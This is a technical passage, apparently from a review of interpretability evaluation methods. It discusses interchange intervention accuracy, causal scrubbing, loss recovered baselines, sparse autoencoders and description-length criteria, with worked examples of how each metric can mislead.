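With (1,0) as the base input and (0,0) as the source, swapping the first number gives the code (1,3). The algorithm now has *E* = "equal" from the source and *p* = 1 from the base, so it predicts "true". No input produces the code (1,3), so we can convert it into the activations (1,1), whose total of 2 makes the network output "true". Of the twelve mixed codes, three require "true" and nine require "false". If we give each one its own activation vector with a total on the correct side of 1.8, all 16 swaps succeed and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

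We had to consult the algorithm to fill in this table. The network contributed only its final threshold and the map supplied the rest of the computation, so the perfect score reflects the map. A rotation can't achieve this score, because on the swap just described the total is at most 1.35 at any angle, and the network outputs "false".

### Training powerful maps on untrained networks

The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network (RevNet) and trained it the same way.

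The first task, taken from the original DAS experiments, was to compare two pairs of objects. With linear maps, IIA fell substantially at the last of the network's three layers, as it had in those experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect at every layer. The pattern that had seemed to show where the network stores its variables was therefore partly a result of using linear maps. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% IIA on an untrained network with random weights, on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

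One algorithm's IIA stayed at around 50% with every map. This algorithm copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. When Sutter and colleagues trained the RevNet on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those same examples, but with 1,280,000 examples it never passed 55%. They conclude that a map of the kind in the proof probably exists but that their RevNet was too small to represent it.

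The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. A sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Only the two largest models learn this task. Yet with a RevNet as the map, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. After training, it was lower for the two smallest models.

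The 410-million-weight model starts to solve the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA at every step, including step 0, while the linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. The RevNet result goes further than the theorem, since a random network doesn't solve the task and so breaks the fifth assumption. However, when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five differently seeded versions of the model, one version would not align even with a complex map. They put this down to poor training of the map.

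A random network preserves most of the information in its input, even though it hasn't learned an algorithm. A powerful map can extract that information, compute the algorithm's output from it, and write activations that make the network produce that output.

### Ways to restrain the map

Allowing only linear maps rules out the table of codes. This restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that a network stores each variable in a linear subspace, meaning a set of directions in activation space. Requiring each variable to have its own neurons is stricter, and assumes that individual neurons are the natural units. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that linear storage is not universal. Language models, for example, seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. It isn't clear how much these cases weaken the hypothesis. A circle lies in a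 plane, which a rotation can isolate, and Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that the hypothesis allows features with several dimensions.

Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear storage because the linear map tracked Pythia's performance so closely, but admit they can't justify this formally. They also note that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

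Another option is to allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity, for instance by description length. The penalty for the table of codes would then grow quickly, because the table needs 16 entries for four inputs and a million for a thousand, while the size of a rotation of the same layer doesn't depend on the number of inputs. This approach assumes that the network stores its variables in a way that is simple by the chosen measure. It also requires deciding how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are models trained to read a variable off a network's activations. A complex probe may memorise the answers, and researchers proposed several ways to measure or limit complexity but didn't agree on any of them.

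Gauderis and colleagues avoid setting an exchange rate by fixing the required faithfulness first, and they make that requirement stricter than agreement on outputs. For each component *f* that an explanation covers, they require

d( f, f̂ ) ≤ ε

where f̂ is what someone could reconstruct of the component from the explanation alone, d measures the difference and ε is a tolerance that the user sets. Knowing whether *p* equals *q* doesn't determine h₁ or h₂, so the explanation using *E* would have to include the table of codes to meet this condition, and the table would then count towards its complexity.

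The remaining reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. In Sutter and colleagues' main language experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When the test names were entirely different, even a complex map (a RevNet) could no longer align the algorithm with the random network. On the trained network, the RevNet still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

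This reply assumes that a network which really uses a variable stores it in the same form for unfamiliar inputs as for familiar ones. It seems the most promising of the three, because it distinguished a trained network from an untrained one without assuming that variables are stored linearly. But the evidence so far comes from one algorithm and one size of model, and the result depends heavily on what counts as unfamiliar. New sentences with familiar names were not enough to distinguish the two networks.

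### Dormant pathways

Even a linear map can find something that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which patching a subspace changes the output as predicted, but through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. This happens when the subspace combines two directions. One varies with the feature of interest but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies on normal data.

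Suppose part of a network's state consists of two numbers, *d* and *m*. They are (1, 0) on the source input and (−1, 0) on the base input, so *d* carries the feature. Later layers ignore *d* and add *m* to the output, but *m* is always 0. We can patch different parts of this state from the source run into the base run.

| What we patch | State afterwards | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| *d* alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
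| *m* alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| both, i.e. the whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| the diagonal direction (1,1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| the diagonal direction (1,−1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Patching along (1,1) moves the state halfway towards the source in *d* and pushes *m* to a value it never otherwise takes. DAS could easily find this direction, which is only a 45-degree rotation away. Makelov and colleagues show that larger subspaces don't remove the problem, because one can extend a misleading direction into a misleading subspace by adding directions that barely vary with the feature.

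Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this reading in a 2024 reply. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, one of their arguments is that an explanation found by DAS is still useful because it lets us predict and manipulate the model. Sutter and colleagues report that the reply also argues that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. This defence is reasonable if the aim is control, since patching along (1,1) in the example above does control the output. But the network doesn't use this direction to pass on the feature, because on ordinary inputs nothing reaches the output through *m*.

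In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain more generally how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching all of it. They prove that if we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. In the table, +1 and −1 add up to 0. Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only when patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. The larger effect needn't mean that the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

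Tanyel and Ayvaz find published results in which DAS has a larger effect than patching the whole state. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole state. In another example, a small language model classifies a film review, and patching a single DAS direction just before the output changes the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. The excess is largely due to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it targeted the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared in tests just before the output in fourteen models. Deeper inside the networks, DAS produced effects even at some places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

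Whole-state patching needs no training, so it makes a good reference. Reporting it beside every learned result would be an easy safeguard. IIA can miss the problem because it measures only which answer scores highest, not by how much.

### Many valid explanations of one small network

Researchers can find rival explanations even with an ordinary map. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues ask whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They borrow the term "identifiable" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. They train networks small enough to search almost exhaustively, including one that computes exclusive or with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

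One search of the network started from circuits and found 85 sub-networks that compute exclusive or perfectly on their own. On average, each had 535.8 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500. A second search started from algorithms. It tested two candidates and found 159 alignment maps with perfect IIA, including some for each candidate. There are 56 ways to write exclusive or as a formula of the permitted depth, so a fuller search might well have found more maps.

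As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

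Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons, so some of the incompatible explanations they counted may reflect real redundancy in the network. Toy networks with two inputs also give an experimenter very few ways to tell explanations apart, and nobody has run a comparable search on a large language model. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

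Whether this is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities and make the same predictions. Explanations at different levels of detail needn't conflict either, but Méloux and colleagues held the level and the goal fixed. If two such explanations disagree about an untested input or intervention, at least one of them is wrong there. A claim that a model uses one particular algorithm needs evidence against the alternatives, and a perfect score isn't enough. In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

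### Comparing interpretations without naming them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose asking whether two networks share an interpretation, which doesn't require first finding the right algorithm. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list every such network, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. They make a variant of each network by altering components outside the circuit for the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or of the other network. Activations count as closer if they are easier to convert into each other by a linear transformation. If the two networks share an interpretation, the variant and the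 other network should each be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

They tried this first on networks whose algorithms they knew. They hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of naming the recipient in a sentence. Congruity averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly close to GPT-2 models.

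If the method proves reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one with the same interpretation. But the problems above still apply. The similarity measure is linear, so it could miss a match between networks that store the same variables in different non-linear forms. The method also needs a circuit to identify which components are safe to alter, and Méloux and colleagues found that circuits are not unique.

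Hu and colleagues address this with rules of inference, most of them drawn from the history of neuroscience. They start from the principle that every mechanistic claim depends on how the researcher measured it, and an alignment map is clearly part of the measurement. They also ask how a mechanism's components depend on one another. To establish what a component does, they recommend predicting which downstream quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. The second kind of prediction would help expose a dormant pathway.

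One of their examples suggests testing some rival circuits together as well as separately. In mice preparing to move, a region in both halves of the brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the end of the delay before the movement. Either side can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other. An experimenter who silenced only one side at a time might have reported two competing explanations, but the tests together showed a single mechanism with a backup.

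## Loss recovered: how much of the performance an explanation preserves

Interchange interventions test whether a network and a proposed algorithm give the same answers. A looser and very common test concerns only performance. Researchers replace part of the network with the explanation and measure how much worse the modified network does on ordinary data. They usually report this as loss recovered, a percentage that depends heavily on the baseline they choose.

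### The formula and its baselines

Let L_net be the network's average loss, L_exp its loss with the explanation in place, and L_base its loss when the same part of the network carries no information about the input. Then

loss recovered = (L_base − L_exp) / (L_base − L_net)

An explanation scores 100% if it fully preserves performance and 0% if it does no better than the baseline. Scores can also be negative or above 100%, so they aren't true proportions.

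Researchers commonly remove the information in one of three ways. Zero ablation sets the activations to zero, mean ablation fixes them at their average over the data, and resampling ablation replaces them with those from another randomly chosen input.

Suppose an activation *h* is 9 on half the inputs, where the right answer is −1, and 11 on the other half, where the right answer is +1. The network outputs *h* − 10, so its mean squared error is zero. If we set *h* to 0, the output is always −10 and the loss is 101. Fixing *h* at its mean of 10 gives a loss of 1. Resampling *h* from a random input gives the wrong value half the time, with a squared error of 4, so the loss is 2.

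| What replaces *h* | Loss | Recovered, zero baseline | Recovered, mean baseline | Recovered, resampling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true value | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 when *h* is 11, otherwise 10 | 0.5 | 99.5% | 50% | 75% |
| Always 10 | 1 | 99.0% | 0% | 50% |
| The value from a random input | 2 | 98.0% | −100% | 0% |

The explanation "always 10" contains no information about the input, but it recovers 99% of the loss against the zero baseline because nearly all the damage from setting *h* to zero comes from losing the constant 10.

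Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) argues for resampling. A researcher who calls a component unimportant usually means that its activations carry no information relevant to the task, rather than that the network would work without it. Resampling keeps the component's usual range of values and breaks only their connection to the input. It is also more lenient than mean ablation in this example, because random values hurt performance more than a constant does.

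### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research extended resampling from single components to whole hypotheses. Each hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence that pairs each node of the interpretation with a node of the network. The correspondence only implies which differences between inputs don't matter. If two inputs give the same value at a node of the interpretation, swapping the paired node's activation between them should leave performance unchanged. Unlike an alignment map, the correspondence doesn't translate activations into values.

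Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps at once as the hypothesis permits:

1. Choose a reference input at random and keep its right answer.
2. Start at the output and take each network node that feeds into it.
3. If the node has a partner in the interpretation, choose a random input that agrees with the reference on the partner's value. This input now replaces the reference for everything upstream of that node.
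4. If the node has no partner, take its activation from any random input.
5. Work back through the network in the same way, with fresh random choices at each node that has a partner.
6. Compute the output and its loss against the answer from step 1, then average over many repetitions.

We can try this on the exclusive-or network, where h₁ = a + b, h₂ is 1 only on the input (1,1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. The hypothesis is that h₁ represents OR and h₂ represents AND. With (1,1) as the reference, h₁ may come from any input where OR is true, so it is 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. h₂ can come only from (1,1), so it is 1. The output is therefore −1 with probability 2/3, when it should be 0. Over all four reference inputs, the average squared error is 1/3.

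Redwood's baseline for a classifier is the loss after shuffling the correct labels among the inputs. Here that loss is 1/2, so the OR hypothesis recovers 33% of the loss. Under the hypothesis that h₁ instead represents the count of ones, only inputs with the same count are interchangeable, and 100% of the loss is recovered.

### Parentheses and repeated text

Redwood first studied a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers believed that two of its attention heads checked whether the string started with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, and that a third checked whether the nesting depth ever became negative. This main claim recovered 88% of the loss when they added details about how the first two heads got their information, and 84% when they added such details about the third head. All the claims together recovered 72%.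 More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, and testing the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

The figure of 72% is hard to interpret. Shuffling the answers gave a loss of 4.30, compared with 0.0003 for the intact network, and the full hypothesis left a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always reported a 26% chance would have a loss of 0.57 and recover 87% on the same scale. The network nearly always gave one answer a probability close to 1, so each harmful swap raised the loss a lot, and making its predictions less confident would probably lower the scrubbed loss a good deal. The percentage therefore partly measures confidence, and isn't a reliable guide to how much of the mechanism the researchers had found.

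A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, examines a language model with two layers of attention. Induction heads help a model continue repeated text. If B followed A earlier, they raise the probability of B after the next A. In the standard account, a first-layer head copies information about A to the position of B. When A comes up again, a second-layer head uses this information to find B and copies B into the prediction.

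The researchers measured loss only after words for which induction tends to be useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when they fed the induction heads a different text. The standard account recovered 35% of this gap, leaving a loss of about 0.194. They then revised the account several times.

| What the induction heads may use from the real text | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
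| Only the pathways in the standard account | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with their attention taken from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Also the last three words when searching for a match | 76% |
| Also several first-layer heads left fully intact | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but with three heads treated as attending only to the current word when forming the search | 86% |

They preferred the last version, which scored 86%, to the one that scored 91% because it made more specific claims. The score alone couldn't have justified that choice. The results are good evidence that the standard account was incomplete for this model, since the missing pathways accounted for most of the heads' contribution, but weaker evidence that the 86% version is right.

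A few months later, one author wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, still called the measure the most reasonable one available, but he had also concluded that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any network beyond a toy. Redwood Research had hoped for a general test of explanations. Its results were mostly evidence against the explanations it tried, and they led the group to give up interpretability work.

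### A dictionary in place of the activations

For a sparse autoencoder, the explanation is the reconstruction x̂, which replaces the activation vector *x* while the model runs. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the usual formula for loss recovered, with zero ablation as the baseline. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, uses the same baseline.

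Setting a language model's main stream of activations to zero ruins its predictions, so a high score against this baseline is as easy to get as in the example with *h*. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation. They thought this figure misleading and proposed instead measuring the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss, as a share of the compute used to train the original. GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

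An invented example shows how both figures can be true. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 under zero ablation and to 2.2 with the autoencoder in place. The autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss. If reducing the loss of such a model from 2.2 to 2.0 takes ten times the training compute, the same result is equivalent to losing 90% of that compute. The last few tenths of loss take a lot of compute to remove, and a model's more difficult abilities may depend on removing them.

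Compute-equivalent loss is easier to interpret than a percentage of an arbitrary gap, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in comparable models. It is also still based on an average, so a smaller model with the same loss needn't make the same mistakes.

Later results are in a similar range. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) uses a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate one of the model's layers. Replacing a single layer of a Pythia model with the transcoder raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on only 25% of the data. The experimenters then had another language model predict the features' activations from written descriptions, and put those predictions into the transcoder. Ordinary loss recovered doesn't depend on what anyone thinks the features mean, but this test covers the descriptions as well as the transcoder, so it can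 only be harder to pass.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction (how closely a substitute matches a layer's output) from replacement (how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's with the substitute in place). On reconstruction, transcoders fell between two kinds of substitute built from the model's own neurons, but on replacement they did substantially worse than any neuron-based substitute. A small error in the activations can apparently change the predictions a great deal if it lies in a direction that later layers use.

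### Errors that cancel

A substitute can match a model's average loss while making different predictions. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 on each of two inputs, for a loss of one bit each time. A substitute that gives it 1/4 on the first input and 1 on the second has a loss of two bits and then zero. The average is still one bit, so the substitute recovers 100% of the loss even though both of its probabilities differ from the model's.

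The usual remedy is to compare predictions directly using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. Gao and colleagues' 2024 paper and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* both report it.

KL divergence doesn't detect errors that cancel before they reach the output. Suppose three components change the score of the right answer by +2, +1 and −1. An explanation that includes only the first gives the correct total of 2, although it leaves out two parts of the mechanism. Redwood Research describes a realistic case where a network has a useful rule of thumb and other circuits that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, those circuits only hurt performance, so an incomplete explanation that omits them scores better.

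Scrubbing can also remove harmful noise. If two errors tend to occur together, drawing them from separate inputs makes their sum less variable and may lower the loss. In the parentheses network, drawing parts of one activation from separate inputs raised the recovered loss from 77% to 84%, but the researchers didn't believe the improvement was real.

Redwood's proposed answer was an adversary who may add details to a hypothesis and tries to change its score as much as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a language model with 67 million weights. The method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the originals, and trains the pieces so that only a few matter on any given input. Removing any combination of the others, wholly or partly, should then leave the output unchanged. An earlier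 method tried random combinations, while this one searches for the most damaging one. In the example with three components, an adversary could remove only the +1, and the score would fall from 2 to 1. Preserving the output under the most damaging combination is a much stricter requirement than a good average under one fixed ablation, though a search can still miss the worst combination.

### False hypotheses and hidden failures

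Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If the input (1,1) never appears, "at least one input is 1" and "the number of ones" divide the remaining inputs the same way, and the false OR hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. If (1,1) makes up one input in a thousand and the other three are equally common, the hypothesis still recovers about 99.6%, even though the scrubbed network almost always outputs −1 instead of 0 on (1,1).

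Researchers can address this by measuring the loss separately on the behaviour of interest, as they did in the induction experiment by selecting words where induction is useful. But they have to know which behaviours to select, and they may not know about a rare dangerous one. They also need suitable data. Redwood's method can swap activations only between inputs in the dataset, which may contain no second input that qualifies if the hypothesis is very specific.

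Redwood Research replied that explanations of networks are always open to revision, and that passing the test shouldn't count as proof. One author later suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs on which the network fails.

A confirmed prediction about a model's behavior is better evidence for a proposed mechanism than a few more points of recovered loss. For example, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. In one model, they found a circuit that decides whether to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If that is right, a long list should dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model did fail on longer lists, and so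 did ordinary models of similar ability.

### No price on size

Loss recovered does not account for the length of an explanation, so a complete copy of the network recovers 100%, as does a hypothesis that permits no swaps. Similarly, an autoencoder with unlimited features could give every activation vector its own dictionary entry and reconstruct each one with a single active feature. Gao and colleagues (2024) call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting", even though it would score perfectly on both reconstruction and sparsity.

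Defenders don't usually claim that loss recovered is enough. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an autoencoder. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs and found that gains on these standard measures didn't reliably improve results on practical tasks. The Matryoshka design did slightly worse on the standard measures but much better at separating concepts.

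Another answer is to hold the loss fixed and compare something else. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) first matches most of its methods to within 0.001 of the same loss, then compares how much data they need. Gao and colleagues set a target loss of 0.15 on each of 20 simple coding tasks and looked for the smallest circuit in their weight-sparse models that reached it, with every other node fixed at its mean. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Removing the circuits from otherwise intact models severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

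Some published circuits include connections that contribute little to their performance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six published circuits separately for whether they preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part is needed. For two of the six, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well the circuit approximated the model.

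The number of connections is a reasonable measure of complexity for a circuit made of the network's own parts. When an explanation uses a dictionary of features, counting only the active features leaves out the complexity of the dictionary itself, which is very large for 16 million features.

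## Description length: explanation as compression

Description length measures a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and its active features in the same unit, bits. It adds the bits needed to send the dictionary to the bits needed to send the activations to someone who already has the dictionary. The best explanation by this criterion has the smallest total. Researchers disagree mostly about what to compress, because a short description of a network's activations may not describe what the network does with them.

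### Two-part codes

Statisticians call this principle minimum description length. Given some data *x*, we choose the explanation E that minimises

L(E) + L(x | E)

L(E) is the number of bits needed to state the explanation E, and L(x | E) is the number needed to state the data x to someone who already knows E.

Suppose a coin lands heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses. Sending the tosses one by one takes 1,000 bits. We could instead use 10 bits to state the number of heads, then send the tosses in a code designed for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. On average, that code takes H(0.9) = 0.469 bits per toss, where

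H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. The total is about 479 bits. Surprise accounting, a way of grading heuristic arguments, also adds up two costs in bits.

### A sparse autoencoder as a code

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the principle to sparse autoencoders. The sender transmits the dictionary of features once, then lists the active features and their strengths for each activation vector. The receiver uses these to approximate the vector. The sender doesn't transmit corrections, so the researcher sets a tolerance for either the reconstruction error or the rise in the language model's loss, and compares only autoencoders that stay within it.

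They also require independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately, so explaining several features together takes no more than explaining each one. Without it, a reader of a dictionary with 25,000 features might have to consider more than 300 million pairs.

The number of bits per activation vector is then at most about

L₀ (B + log₂ D)

Here L₀ is the average number of active features, B is the number of bits used to state a feature's strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary, so log₂ D bits are enough to identify one. In an invented example with B = 7, a larger dictionary makes the code sparser but longer.

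| Features in dictionary | Bits per active feature | Active features | Bits per activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 40 | 680 |
| 65,536 | 7 + 16 = 23 | 32 | 736 |

The larger dictionary would give the shorter code only if it needed 29 active features or fewer.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to a published autoencoder for layer 8 of GPT-2. The autoencoder has 25,000 features, about 65 of which are active at a time. With B = 7, the code takes 1,405 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Sending GPT-2's 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoder because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

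The sparsest possible dictionary has a separate entry for every activation vector that could occur. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the autoencoder's training texts were 128 tokens long, so this dictionary would need 50,257¹²⁸ entries. Only one is active at a time, but identifying it takes 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues give the total as 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied 1,999 by 7, but their formula adds the two numbers, which gives about 2,006. The sparsest code is still longer than the autoencoder's, but by much less than they report, and it takes fewer bits than sending the raw activations.

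Even this result depends on allowing for every possible text. For a fixed collection of a billion activation vectors, naming an entry takes only 30 bits, so the formula gives 37 bits per vector for a dictionary with one entry per vector. This would be by far the shortest code if we didn't count the bits needed to send the dictionary. The formula omits those bits because a dictionary of fixed size takes the same number of bits however many activations are sent. This is reasonable for 25,000 features, whose dictionary takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number, or 0.13 bits per vector when spread over a billion vectors. But a dictionary with one entry per vector grows with the data and adds 5,376 bits per vector, as many as sending the raw activations would take.

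Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of many sizes and compared those with the same mean squared error, about 0.015. Rounding the feature strengths to about 5 bits changed this error by only about 0.0001. They then calculated each autoencoder's description length from how often each rounded value occurred.

Narrow dictionaries with many active features gave long descriptions, and their features were dots and small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries also gave long descriptions, because specifying which features were active took many bits. Their features looked like whole digits from the training set. A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. This result is encouraging, although the only evidence that strokes are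 the right parts is that they look right to people.

### When a split feature is worth its bits

As a dictionary grows, it often replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Some splits mark a real distinction, but Ayonrinde and colleagues also mention a case with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

Minimizing the number of active features encourages splitting features whether or not the splits are useful. Suppose features A and B are each present in 10% of activation vectors. One dictionary could have an entry for each and use both when both are present. A second could have three entries, for A alone, B alone and the two together, so that at most one is ever active. The second dictionary is always sparser, but which one needs fewer bits, measured as the sum of the entropies of its entries, depends on how often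 A and B occur together.

| A and B occur together in | Active entries, two-entry dictionary | Active entries, three-entry dictionary | Bits, two-entry dictionary | Bits, three-entry dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of vectors (as expected by chance) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of vectors | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The extra entry makes the code much shorter if A and B usually occur together, but if they are unrelated, it makes the code sparser but longer.

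A shorter code can also be less sparse. Suppose 20% of texts mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. Separate entries for "bird" and "other animal" average 0.20 active entries and 0.896 bits per text. Another code has one entry for "animal" and, only when it is active, a second for whether the animal is a bird. This averages 0.25 active entries but 0.884 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest autoencoders that arrange features in trees, which would never score best on measures of sparsity.

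### The same activations in two different networks

All these codes describe the data passing through a network, which may tell us little about its computation. In the exclusive-or network, the inner values (h₁, h₂) are always (0,0), (1,0) or (2,1), and the output is h₁ − 2h₂. If we change the weight −2 to −1, the output becomes h₁ − h₂ and the network computes OR. The inner values stay the same, so however well we compress them, we can't learn from them which function the network computes. Any code for them has the same length in both networks, and if all four inputs are equally common, the best code averages 1.5 bits per input.

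Setting the tolerance by the language model's loss answers part of this objection, because reconstruction errors then matter only if they change the model's predictions. But the code doesn't describe how the model computes those predictions. In the MNIST experiment, the autoencoder compressed images directly, so there was no other network to explain.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts that nobody specified beforehand, a use that fits this picture. Some of their examples are findings about collections of text. In congressional speeches, one feature picks out criticism of inaction by Congress and another picks out people named Katie or Kathryn. Peng and colleagues also review less favorable evaluations. On 113 classification tasks, classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than those using the language model's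 own activations. In a separate study, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than the features at making a model write about a chosen concept.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability methods, gives the example of a model with a "Paris feature". Finding the feature doesn't tell us how the model builds it from simpler parts or how the model uses it.

### Which readouts survive compression

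Two codes that describe the same data equally sparsely can preserve different information. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, studies this with linear readouts, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstruction, then measures how much their predictions differ. In a small constructed example, two reconstructions each use one active feature per input and have the same squared error, 0.25. One preserves the first of two readouts perfectly and distorts the second, and the other does the reverse.

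Deshpande trained autoencoders on activations from one layer of GPT-2 small, with an added penalty for such distortion. The autoencoders had 16,384 features, about 32 of them active at a time. Across three pairs of runs, the penalty reduced distortion on new data by 10.6–11.4% without making the reconstruction worse. The autoencoders trained with the penalty were clearly better on 67–69% of a large set of randomly chosen readouts and clearly worse on 9–10%.

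Preserving more readouts didn't reliably preserve the model's behaviour. When Deshpande put the reconstructions into GPT-2, the new ones kept predictions on everyday text slightly closer to the intact model's than the ordinary ones did, as measured by KL divergence. But accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new ones on a test that requires choosing the right name to complete a sentence. In one pair of autoencoders trained on a Pythia model, probes limited to five features also did slightly worse with the new version.

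These effects are small and come mostly from one layer of one small model, but they show that codes with the same number of features and nearly the same sparsity can differ in what they preserve. The network's later layers can't adjust to a reconstruction the way a probe can.

### Compressing the weights

Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed compressing the mechanism instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). All the weights of a network form one long list of numbers, θ, which APD writes as a sum of components:

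θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

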